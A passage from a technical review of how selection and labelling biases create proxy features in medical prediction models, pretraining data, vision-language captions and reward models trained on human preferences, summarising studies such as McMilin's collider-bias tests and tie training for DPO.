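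Their remedy was to withhold a small share of alerts at random. If the system withholds 5% of alerts, doctors still order those tests, and each result gets a weight of 20. The weighted AUC matched the true one at every alert threshold they tried, though the estimates became noisier as the share of withheld alerts fell. The method works because it randomly selects which confident predictions to check, so unrecorded judgement can't affect the selection. For the same reason, hospitals would have to discard the results of tests that doctors ordered despite an alert. The information justifies an unnecessary blood test, but random biopsies would be much harder to justify.

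Selective labels can harm the model as well as its monitoring if developers retrain it only on the cases it accepted. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that the retrained model can end up as far from the right one as the allowed settings permit, even if the population never changes. In their example, translated into lending, every applicant would repay. A feature has the value −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The model multiplies it by a weight between zero and some maximum, and the lender accepts anyone whose score is not negative. With labels for everyone, the best weight is zero. But if the model starts with any positive weight, the lender accepts only applicants with +1 and sees that all of them repay. Retraining then raises the weight to the maximum, so a feature unrelated to repayment determines who gets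 a loan.

This example is deliberately extreme. The model has no constant term, so it can only use the feature to represent the fact that accepted applicants repay. The proof shows that retraining on accepted cases isn't guaranteed to work in general, but it doesn't show that retraining usually fails. The researchers' alternative keeps rejected applicants in the training data, assigns each a range of possible repayment probabilities, and trains against the worst case within that range. This limits how far the result of each update can be from the one that full labels would give, and the limit shrinks as the ranges narrow or more applicants get labels. In lending simulations, this method performed almost as well as retraining with every label.

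Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about feedback in general. If some part of the target does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a recommended item, retraining can find that part even when the model's influence on the target is far larger. This is compatible with the lending result, because Hardt's result concerns models that change outcomes, whereas in the lending example the outcomes stay the same and most are missing. Older data may help with either problem. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of feedback loops in healthcare in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. One likely reason is that the earliest records predate the model.

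### Counting untested patients as healthy

Many developers label unverified patients healthy instead of dropping them, because a model trained only on verified patients may not work for the rest. This gives the wrong label to unverified patients who are ill, and it can reverse the direction of a proxy. Among patients with a negative test, 12 of 830 at Hospital B (1.4%) would be labeled ill, compared with 2.4% at Hospital A, so Hospital B would look safer. If the developer dropped the unverified patients instead, Hospital B would look more than five times as dangerous as Hospital A.

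*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines when this practice makes a model work less well for one group of patients than for another. In the paper's simulations, different testing rates did no harm if the groups were otherwise identical. They did harm when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, because that group contained most of the cases. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group, the AUC gap between the groups stayed at or below 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. The model also still ranked patients well if doctors tested strictly in order of risk within each group, because the cases they missed were then the lowest-risk ones.

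The researchers also compared testing rates across about 418,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset that many developers use. Black patients were less likely than white patients to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest x-rays. This does not prove that doctors undertested them, because the researchers did not control for the risk of disease.

Training on tested patients alone would avoid the false labels, and in a large enough sample it would give the correct risks if the data recorded everything relevant. But Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that doctors often follow sharp rules about whom to test, so few tested patients resemble the untested ones. Their method trains a first model on tested patients and uses its predictions as provisional labels for everyone else. It then refits the model, lowering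 the predicted risk of untested patients whom doctors would normally have tested, and repeats the labeling and refitting until the predictions settle. If doctors never test patients of some kind, the method keeps its initial predictions for them. On simulated data and on a sepsis task that combined real records with simulated testing decisions, the method reduced differences between groups without ranking patients less accurately overall.

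De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' decisions as labels where the experts nearly always agree. They studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome, whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years, is known only for investigated reports. If workers had less than a 5% chance of investigating a report, the researchers labeled it as low risk. This barely changed accuracy on the real data, where few reports were so clear-cut. The researchers also used partly artificial data in which the workers' confident dismissals were correct by design. There, a model trained only on investigated reports overestimated the risk of dismissed ones, and adding the labels largely fixed this. The method depends on the experts being right, and a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic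 Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), warns that experts may agree because they share a bias, which the data alone cannot rule out.

### Labels that contain the test, and labels that are wrong

Even if every patient has a label, the test may have helped to produce it. Suppose a doctor who has seen the test result diagnoses all 1,000 patients. In a random half of cases, the other evidence is inconclusive and the doctor follows the test result. The doctor therefore records 10 of the 20 missed patients as healthy and 45 of the 90 false alarms as ill. Measured against these diagnoses, the test has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95%. This is called incorporation bias. Unlike partial verification with random checks, it misleads a model that sees the test result. The model would learn that a positive test means a 74% risk of illness, when the true risk is 47%.

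The bias also affects any feature that causes test errors. Old scars cause false alarms, so the doctor records 22.5% of patients with a scar as ill, compared with 11% of the others. A model trained without the test result would learn that a scar roughly doubles the risk. With the same test and patients, partial verification made scars look protective.

Medical labels often depend on a doctor's judgment, so a model can learn to predict that judgment instead of the disease. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that developers train radiology programs to predict radiologists' diagnoses. If the label comes from a written report on the same x-ray, any feature that misled the radiologist also predicts the label. Chang and colleagues note that some definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, include a doctor's order for a blood culture. A model given that order as an input can predict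 the label partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Blinding the people who make the diagnosis to the test result would prevent some of this, but Cortes and colleagues found that few of the thyroid studies reported blinding between those who read the scans and those who examined the cells.

Other labels measure something different from the target. A well-known program for choosing patients for extra care used treatment cost as a stand-in for medical need. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite the finding that Black patients in the United States often cost considerably less to treat than white patients with similar needs, so a model that predicts cost accurately can rank healthier white patients above sicker Black ones. Purely random errors would have blurred the difference between high and low need without favouring either group.

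Sometimes no correct label can exist. For example, treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient with a brain injury would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores a model separately on patients with an actual outcome and on those without one, using experts' guesses about what would have happened for the second group. The guesses are an imperfect standard, but separating the groups at least shows how much of a model's score depends on them.

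A developer usually cannot find such errors by inspecting the dataset. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that biased labels and real differences between groups can look identical in observational data, and that telling them apart may require a dedicated experiment.

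## Which of these biases affect models trained on web data, and does scale remove them?

In pretraining, a language model's only target is the next word in the text, so a label cannot be wrong in the way a medical diagnosis can. Web text is also not sampled from a defined population, so nobody can check whether it is representative. If an encyclopedia's pages about people born in 1801 mostly use "he", a model that predicts "he" on those pages has learned its training task correctly.

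The model can still learn a proxy, because people rarely want it to continue its training text. They ask it for facts, for code or for a description of a photograph. A proxy feature is then a regularity that holds in the collected text but fails in the world or in the task someone has set. This definition is an inference adapted from the medical one, but Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) come close to it in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They note that models pretrained on images and text have no target label for a particular task, and they look for errors in which a model relies too heavily on a correlation that is often useful but not generally reliable. For example, a model that has learned that umbrellas usually go with rain uses a proxy if it answers "rainy" for a photograph of someone holding an umbrella in visible sunshine.

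Verification bias requires a reference standard that someone applies unevenly. Pretraining has no separate one, so this bias does not arise there. The biases in pretraining come mainly from what people chose to write down and which text enters the collection.

### How Wikipedia can link dates to gender

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, explained how a model trained on Wikipedia could learn to link dates with gender. The share of girls among newborns does not depend on the year, so birth year alone does not predict gender. But birth year and gender both affect a person's chance of having a Wikipedia page. A page requires some public recognition, which requires access to resources, and women's access has become more equal over time. Having a page is therefore a collider, so birth year predicts gender among people with pages.

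Suppose 10 in every 100,000 men born in 1801 have a page, but only 1 in every 100,000 women. For people born in 1981, suppose the figures are 20 and 10. The population odds that a person is a woman are 1 to 1 in both years, so by the selection formula, the odds that a page is about a woman equal the ratio of collection rates. That ratio is 1/10 for 1801 and 1/2 for 1981, which gives women 9% of the pages for 1801 and 33% of those for 1981. Birth year predicts gender in these pages because women's chance of having a page rose relative to men's. If the rates for 1981 were 20 and 2, women would have 9% of the pages in both years, and birth year would not predict gender.

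A follow-up paper, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), compares two questions. Someone guessing the gender of a random person born in 1801 can do little better than chance, but should guess male if the person comes from a random Wikipedia page. People can distinguish the two questions because they know both Wikipedia and the world outside it. A model trained only on selected text has no examples from outside that selection, so it can apply the link between date and gender to any question that mentions a date.

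McMilin tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models pretrained to fill in hidden words. She gave them sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one about somebody who was a teenager in 1953, and changed only the year. Later years made female pronouns more likely. In the original test, on the large version of each model, the correlation between the year and the probability of a female pronoun was above 0.75 for both. Replacing the years with countries, ordered by a ranking of gender equality, gave similar but apparently weaker results. In a follow-up, McMilin used years from 1801 to 2001 and averaged the predictions over 60 wordings for each year. She compared a smaller and a larger version of each model and saw no obvious trend with size.

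These results fit her explanation but do not prove it, because writers once used "he" for people of either sex, which could also link early dates to male pronouns. A comparison of two models gives better evidence that the training text matters. RoBERTa, unlike BERT, was trained partly on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. When McMilin put the names of Reddit forums into the sentences, ordered by the share of women among their commenters, the correlation was roughly five to ten times as strong in RoBERTa as in BERT. Some forum names suggest a gender by themselves, though, and McMilin wanted more robust tests before drawing a firm conclusion.

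The updated version of McMilin's *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) extends the test to models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview. Size made relatively little difference across a thousandfold range of parameters (a model's adjustable weights). The later training that turns a model into an assistant seemed to have the largest effect. The newest model tested dates from early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about 2026 models.

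The link also depended on whether the sentence already made the pronoun clear. In one sentence, a doctor tells a man that he would be at risk without a vaccination. Changing the date shifted RoBERTa-large's pronoun prediction by only 0.1 on McMilin's measure. When she replaced "the man" with "someone", the shift was 16.4. She describes such features as a last resort that a model uses when the text gives no better evidence. Her result suggests that the date does most harm when a question has no determinate answer. Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, used a proxy even though the target was fully visible.

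More text selected in the same way would not remove the link. McMilin cites a proof that nobody can recover the relationship that existed before selection from a sample like this without outside data or further assumptions. In the invented example, a larger encyclopedia compiled in the same way would only give more precise estimates of 9% and 33%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) also represents selection in pretraining data as a collider. It treats the correlations a model learns from that data as a hidden common cause that affects its later answers.

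### Web filters as a referral route

Developers seldom train on raw web pages. Most large open collections of pretraining text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their makers extract the text, drop very short or unsuitable pages, delete duplicates and sometimes keep only the pages that a classifier rates highly. A web page therefore goes through several rounds of selection before it enters a dataset, much as a patient does before reaching a specialist hospital. This comparison is an inference, but *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a source of selection bias. Filters for toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, filters that favor English may shift the mix of topics, and deleting duplicates may change how often a fact appears.

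These filters leave marks that a model can detect. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which collection a passage came from. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl and went through similar filters, yet the model identified the right one 75% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When it had to choose between only C4 and FineWeb, it was right 87% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples from both were right 63% of the time, so a developer who reads through the data will probably miss most of the difference.

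Layout, vocabulary and subject matter all seem to contribute to the fingerprints. After Mansour and Heckel had another model rewrite the passages from C4 and FineWeb, the classifier still told the two datasets apart 83% of the time. Accuracy fell to 66% when the instructions also discouraged line breaks, lists and other formatting. A method that used only how often each word appeared reached 63%.

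The fingerprints also appear in text that trained models generate. Mansour and Heckel took three models, each pretrained by its developers on a different collection, and had them generate passages from a single word or word fragment. A classifier trained on the original collections identified the source of 89% of the generated passages, compared with 90% of real ones.

As with the pathology models that encoded the medical center, encoding the source does not by itself create a proxy. But a model trained on a single collection predicts other text less well. Mansour and Heckel measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a collection called DCLM-Baseline, a model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 54.8, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline itself had 32.3, and a model trained on equal parts of seven collections had 33.4. All three saw the same amount of text,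 so the mixed model's improvement over the C4 model came from variety rather than quantity.

### When a dataset's style predicts the answer

A fingerprint can become a proxy when developers combine datasets that call for different kinds of answers. After pretraining, they fine-tune a model on example answers from many sources, each with its own style. One source may contain examples of writing code and another examples of correcting false claims. The problem is similar to the one in the COVID-19 collections whose positive and negative x-rays came from different places.

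In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced such correlations in Tülu 3, a model with public training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses are in a single programming dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formally worded requests with code, even when they have nothing to do with programming.

The researchers also showed that the training data cause one of these errors. About 250 examples teach Tülu 3 to reject false premises in questions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to do this, but it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Versions trained with fewer such examples, or with added questions about real inventions and their correct answers, denied true facts less often.

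A proxy of this kind can lower test scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the answers use a software package that Tülu 3 cannot run. In its other mathematics data, only 0.07% of the questions contain LaTeX. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 wrote code for the package 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the package's output. A later stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics had not removed this habit.

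Models from late 2025 make similar mistakes. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Using an automated search, Murray and colleagues found inappropriate responses in all six proprietary models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Small changes in wording reduced the failure rates only slightly, so the errors do not depend on one exact phrasing. The companies have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that the style of a dataset caused any particular error.

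### Grammar as a proxy for subject matter

Sentence structure can also become a proxy. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models associate a grammatical pattern (a sequence of parts of speech) with a subject area. If most geography questions share one pattern, a model could respond to the pattern and give less weight to what the words mean. In their example, a model answers "France" both when asked where Paris is located and when asked the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

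To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements that each link two names, such as a city and its country. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern, and the wording was too neutral to reveal which kind it was. They then tested the model on the same kinds of name pairs, using either the pattern it had learned for that kind of fact or a pattern from another kind. The table gives the share of correct answers for the versions of OLMo 2 that can follow instructions.

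| Parameters | Learned pattern | Another subject's pattern | Learned pattern, paraphrased | Another subject's pattern, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 53% | 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 75% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 84% | 50% |

Changing the pattern cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points, so the models had not simply memorized which names go together. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the learned pattern left accuracy at 90% or above. Accuracy fell to 24% or lower only when the researchers filled the pattern with random words. The larger models did much better on paraphrases of the learned pattern but were no less dependent on the pattern itself. The experiment shows that a model can learn this proxy when grammar and subject match perfectly. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary text, where the two match less closely.

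The evidence from existing models is harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues took question templates from a public collection of instructions. They counted a template as familiar to a model if the model answered correctly with it, and unfamiliar otherwise. Then they replaced words with synonyms. In judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters got 85% right with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o got 69% and 36%. Llama 4 Maverick got 33% with both, but when the researchers used opposites instead of synonyms, its accuracy dropped by 45 points from familiar to unfamiliar templates. On a second task, judging whether one sentence implies another, its accuracy changed by at most four points, which they interpret as a sign that it had memorized answers.

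The way they sorted the templates could produce such gaps by itself. A question that a model answered wrongly is likely to be hard for it, so the model will tend to do worse on a reworded version too, whether or not grammar plays a role. The researchers also could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on this collection, and they call those results speculative. For both reasons, the controlled experiment is better evidence.

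### What captions leave out

Even unfiltered data can distort what a model learns, because people do not write down everything they see. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines this reporting bias in the captions used to train vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Someone posting a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people standing behind the field. People usually keep captions brief and relevant, so they rarely mention what is obvious, what is absent or what happened before the picture was taken.

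The researchers searched for words about position, number, negation and time in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. They then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the image. They estimate that 0.1% of captions describe a position, 1.7% a number, 0.1% something absent and 0.2% a relation in time. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions.

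These omissions affected OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION to match images with captions. One of its larger models, ViT-H/14, chose the right caption 26% of the time when the choices differed in an object's position, compared with 25% for guessing. It did better at counting, with 60% compared with 11% for guessing. Captions mention numbers more often than the other three kinds of information.

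The model scored 13% on negation, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Each question showed an object with four captions, each saying that the object lacked some property, and only one caption was true. Kamath and colleagues found that these models tend to ignore the word "not", so they prefer the false captions, which name properties the object does have. The models use matching words as a proxy for a true caption. This works for nearly all web captions because so few contain a negation, but it fails when someone asks what is missing.

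To test whether the omissions come from people's habits, the researchers asked annotators to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to request all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind.

| Kind of information | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Instructions by Kamath and colleagues |
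|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions asked for counts and positions, and annotators supplied more of both but almost nothing about time. People can evidently describe all four, but mostly do so when asked. In a small training test, fine-tuning a model on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, raised its counting accuracy from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples raised it only to 50.7%.

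Reporting bias appears to resemble spectrum bias because both leave whole kinds of cases nearly absent from training. But spectrum bias usually concerns which patients enter a study, whereas here the photographs are present and their descriptions are incomplete.

### The argument that scale removes proxies

There are good reasons to expect larger models and collections to depend less on proxies. A regularity that comes from one website's habits will fail on other websites, so training on varied text discourages a model from relying on it. Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks relied less on a proxy as exceptions to it became more common, and a wider range of sources should supply more exceptions. Mansour and Heckel's results support this argument, since their model trained on a mixed collection predicted text from two outside benchmarks better than any of their single-source models.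 Larger models can also store more detail, and *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) notes that scaling up models and datasets improves accuracy on facts in the pretraining data.

But the argument holds only if the added text breaks the correlation. If every source shares the same habit, a bigger collection repeats it. Kamath and colleagues evaluated 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. Larger scale did not improve performance on position or time. It helped slightly with negation and more with counting, but matching human performance even on counting would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Compared with a model of the same size trained on English captions, a model trained with added captions translated from other languages was less accurate on counting (23% versus 43%) and only slightly more accurate on negation (16% versus 12%).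 This suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

A larger model may also learn a misleading correlation more thoroughly. In a controlled experiment, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* varied the strength of correlations such as the one between surname and region. Stronger correlations consistently led models of different sizes to give more wrong answers, and to give them with high confidence. An older study of BERT, *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024), had mixed results. When used to detect toxic comments, larger models typically raised fewer false alarms about comments that mentioned particular identity groups, but the researchers suspected that these models were also better at picking up associations specific to their pretraining text.

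In the broadest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 open vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models were trained on 24 datasets, which ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. Without extra training for the tests, each model chose the description that best matched each image.

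They used ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and two tests with known proxies. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the proxy is gender. In UrbanCars, the task is to distinguish city cars from country cars, and the proxies are the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow. For CelebA and UrbanCars, they reported accuracy in the group where the model did worst, such as blond men in CelebA. The first two rows of the table give rank correlations, where 1 would mean that larger is always better and 0 that there is no relationship.

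| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only the model grew | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The last row comes from 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model with the same training data and design. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, often by a large amount. Larger size therefore did not reliably help on UrbanCars, but the average loss of 4.2 points is not good evidence that larger models are worse.

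Sarridis and colleagues also found that model size correlated with performance at 0.52 when the background and the nearby object both matched the car, but at only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between performance and the amount of training data was about the same in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models seem to be better at using context, which helps only when the context is informative.

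The evidence on curation, the careful selection of training examples, is less clear than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to curation, but the averages also cover different types of model. Their results allow a fairer comparison between DataComp-1B, a filtered collection, and CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered one of the same size from the same source. Models trained on the filtered collection did much better on ImageNet (77% against 54%) and CelebA (81% against 53%), but both groups averaged 62% on UrbanCars. The filter selected images that matched their captions well, which can remove useless examples without making city cars more common in images of country roads.

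The 194 models are small by the standards of 2026, and many newer models do far better on some of these tasks. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 98% on Kamath and colleagues' position test. GPT-4o scored 92% on position but 22% on negation. The developers have not published full details of their training data, so the improvement could come from scale, data collected to teach the missing skills, or both.

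Comparisons within families of larger models also show no consistent benefit from size. Yang and colleagues built a test from 124 misleading correlations, including the umbrella in sunshine, and generated ten images for each. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored higher than the 11-billion version on ordinary questions (78% against 73%) but lower on the misleading images (38% against 43%). In the automated search by Murray and colleagues, the share of results in which the model wrongly contradicted the user fell from 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 39% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Opus 4.5, the largest of the three. The share with unnecessary code was 28%, 15% and 32% respectively. These models differ in training as well as size. The search was also designed to find failures, so the percentages don't measure how often users would encounter them.

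## What do reward models learn from human preference data?

In preference training, unlike pretraining, a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt serves as a separate reference standard. A reward model trained on these choices can learn a proxy if raters respond to something other than quality, or if the better answers happen to share a visible feature. The main model can then learn the same proxy from the reward model.

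### How developers collect preferences

Lambert (2026) describes the usual process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer chooses prompts, generates two or more answers to each, preferably with a recent version of the model in training, and pays a data company to have people compare them. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser. The winner may still be a poor answer, since the label records only which one the rater preferred and both may be wrong.

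Raters have limited time to check answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, told raters to expect to spend three or four minutes on each comparison, including a written justification. That is long enough to notice tone, layout and obvious mistakes, but not to test a long program or look up a dozen references. Odd remarks can also catch raters' attention. In an example from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked raters' eye movements, the prompt asked for flavorings to mix into beef patties. The rater chose an answer about mayonnaise over one that suggested teriyaki or Cajun seasoning, after looking longest at a remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon.

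Lambert notes that no open model has come with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The evidence therefore comes mainly from public datasets and artificial experiments.

### How choices become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores s(A) and s(B), the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

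P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The difference in scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose raters compare two equally correct answers, one 100 words longer than the other, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Suppose raters also choose a correct answer over an incorrect one of the same length 75% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the correct answer higher by ln 3, or 1.10. If it adds 0.41 for every extra 100 words, an incorrect answer that is 300 words longer than a correct one scores 0.12 higher. Training the main model to maximize this score would lengthen its answers, even though raters chose the shorter answer 40% of the time.

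A reward model can learn to favor length even if raters ignore it. Suppose each pair has a long and a short answer, and only the long one is correct in 40% of pairs, only the short one in 10%, and the two are equally correct in the rest. Raters who care only about correctness, and recognize it as often as before, will choose the long answer 57.5% of the time. A reward model that cannot detect correctness would add 0.30 to the long answer's score, because length is the best evidence of correctness it has. If it could detect correctness, it would give length no weight, because raters choose the long answer only half the time when the two are equally correct.

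Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyzed both routes for a simplified model whose score is a weighted sum of features. They proved that an irrelevant feature generally gets some weight if it is more common in winning answers or correlates with quality, and that more data from the same source does not remove that weight. The two contributions can cancel, however, as they do in the example of the raters who ignore length, provided the model can recognize correct answers. Correlation with quality therefore creates a proxy in this analysis only if the model captures quality imperfectly or the raters' choices depart from the formula. Neural networks may be more prone to learning proxies, since they sometimes rely on one even when the target is fully visible.

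### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to five features more strongly than people do. To isolate each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both would carry any traces of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice served as the human preference.

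The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. On average, the models' rate of choosing the version with the added feature differed from people's by 20.5 percentage points.

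The researchers then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that by itself would add less than 0.2 to the score. On the edited pairs, where the rest of the answer stayed the same, the reward models tended to favor answers with these features (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly disfavored them (−0.12).

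All four models were trained on these pairs, so the comparison does not show that the pairs caused the whole difference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to another source, the language model that the reward model is built on.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and trained them further on the new pairs. They mixed in ordinary examples to limit side effects. The table shows how the repair changed the reward models' disagreement with people.

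| Feature | What the edit does | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Replaces a few specific claims with many general ones | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | Replaces plain words with technical terms | −17.1 points |
| Length | Makes the same points in more words | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | Adds agreement with the user and praise | +3.8 points |
| Structure | Turns prose into a list | +4.7 points |

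Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between models' and people's rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The repair made matters worse for flattery and structure because the reward models had not favored them more than people did. This is probably because the new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, which trains a model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can also redirect optimization towards others.

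Replacing human raters with AI models would not avoid the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the pairs. These models chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Training on tied pairs

A tied pair consists of two equally good answers that differ in something irrelevant. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add such pairs to the training data and pick each winner at random. If the score difference between the two answers is m, the average training loss on the pair is

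−½ [ln P(first wins) + ln P(second wins)], where P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

The average loss on two equally good answers is smallest when m, the difference between their scores, is zero. In the example with a length weight of 0.41, if the answers differ by 100 words, the loss is 0.51 when the rater prefers the longer one and 0.92 when the rater prefers the shorter one, an average of 0.71. Without the length weight, the loss would be 0.69 either way. Because the answers are equally good, changing the weight on quality cannot reduce the loss, so training reduces the weight on length. In an ordinary pair, the answers also differ in quality, which can hide the effect of length.

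The researchers tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same formula to the main model and needs no separate reward model. Features including price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data.

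| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

In a separate experiment with a small neural network, more ordinary data did not have this effect. Accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

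Some ties help more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary pairs, then compute the difference between the scores it gives the two answers in each tie. A tie with a difference of zero has no effect on training, because the model already scores the answers equally. Their simpler selection method picks the ties with the largest differences. The other method, which requires much more computation, estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. Some ties could increase that reliance, because changing one weight causes training to readjust the others, and the estimate accounts for this.

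They tested both methods on the hotel task and on a task where the safer of two answers should win, and where the safer answer usually had more emojis in training. They made the ties by replacing the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis. When the correlation was reversed, 500 ties chosen by score difference gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels, and 500 random ties gave 74.6%. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The simpler method matched the more demanding one on hotels and beat it on emojis.

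These experiments show that ties can remove reliance on a known irrelevant feature, but because the researchers decided in advance what was irrelevant, the experiments don't show how to find equally good answers in ordinary preference data. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader asked what happens if people can judge only how good an answer looks. The respondent conceded that ties cannot take a model beyond the best judgment available. Careful reviewers could still supply ties that reduce reliance on features that sway hurried reviewers. Ties can also reduce reliance on features nobody has listed, as long as the paired answers differ in them.

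### Raters as an imperfect reference standard

In the medical scheme, a rater's choice is an imperfect reference standard for answer quality. Partial verification, in which some cases have no label, does not apply when developers pay for comparisons, because nearly every pair gets a label. This classification is an inference, since the papers on reward models do not use the medical categories.

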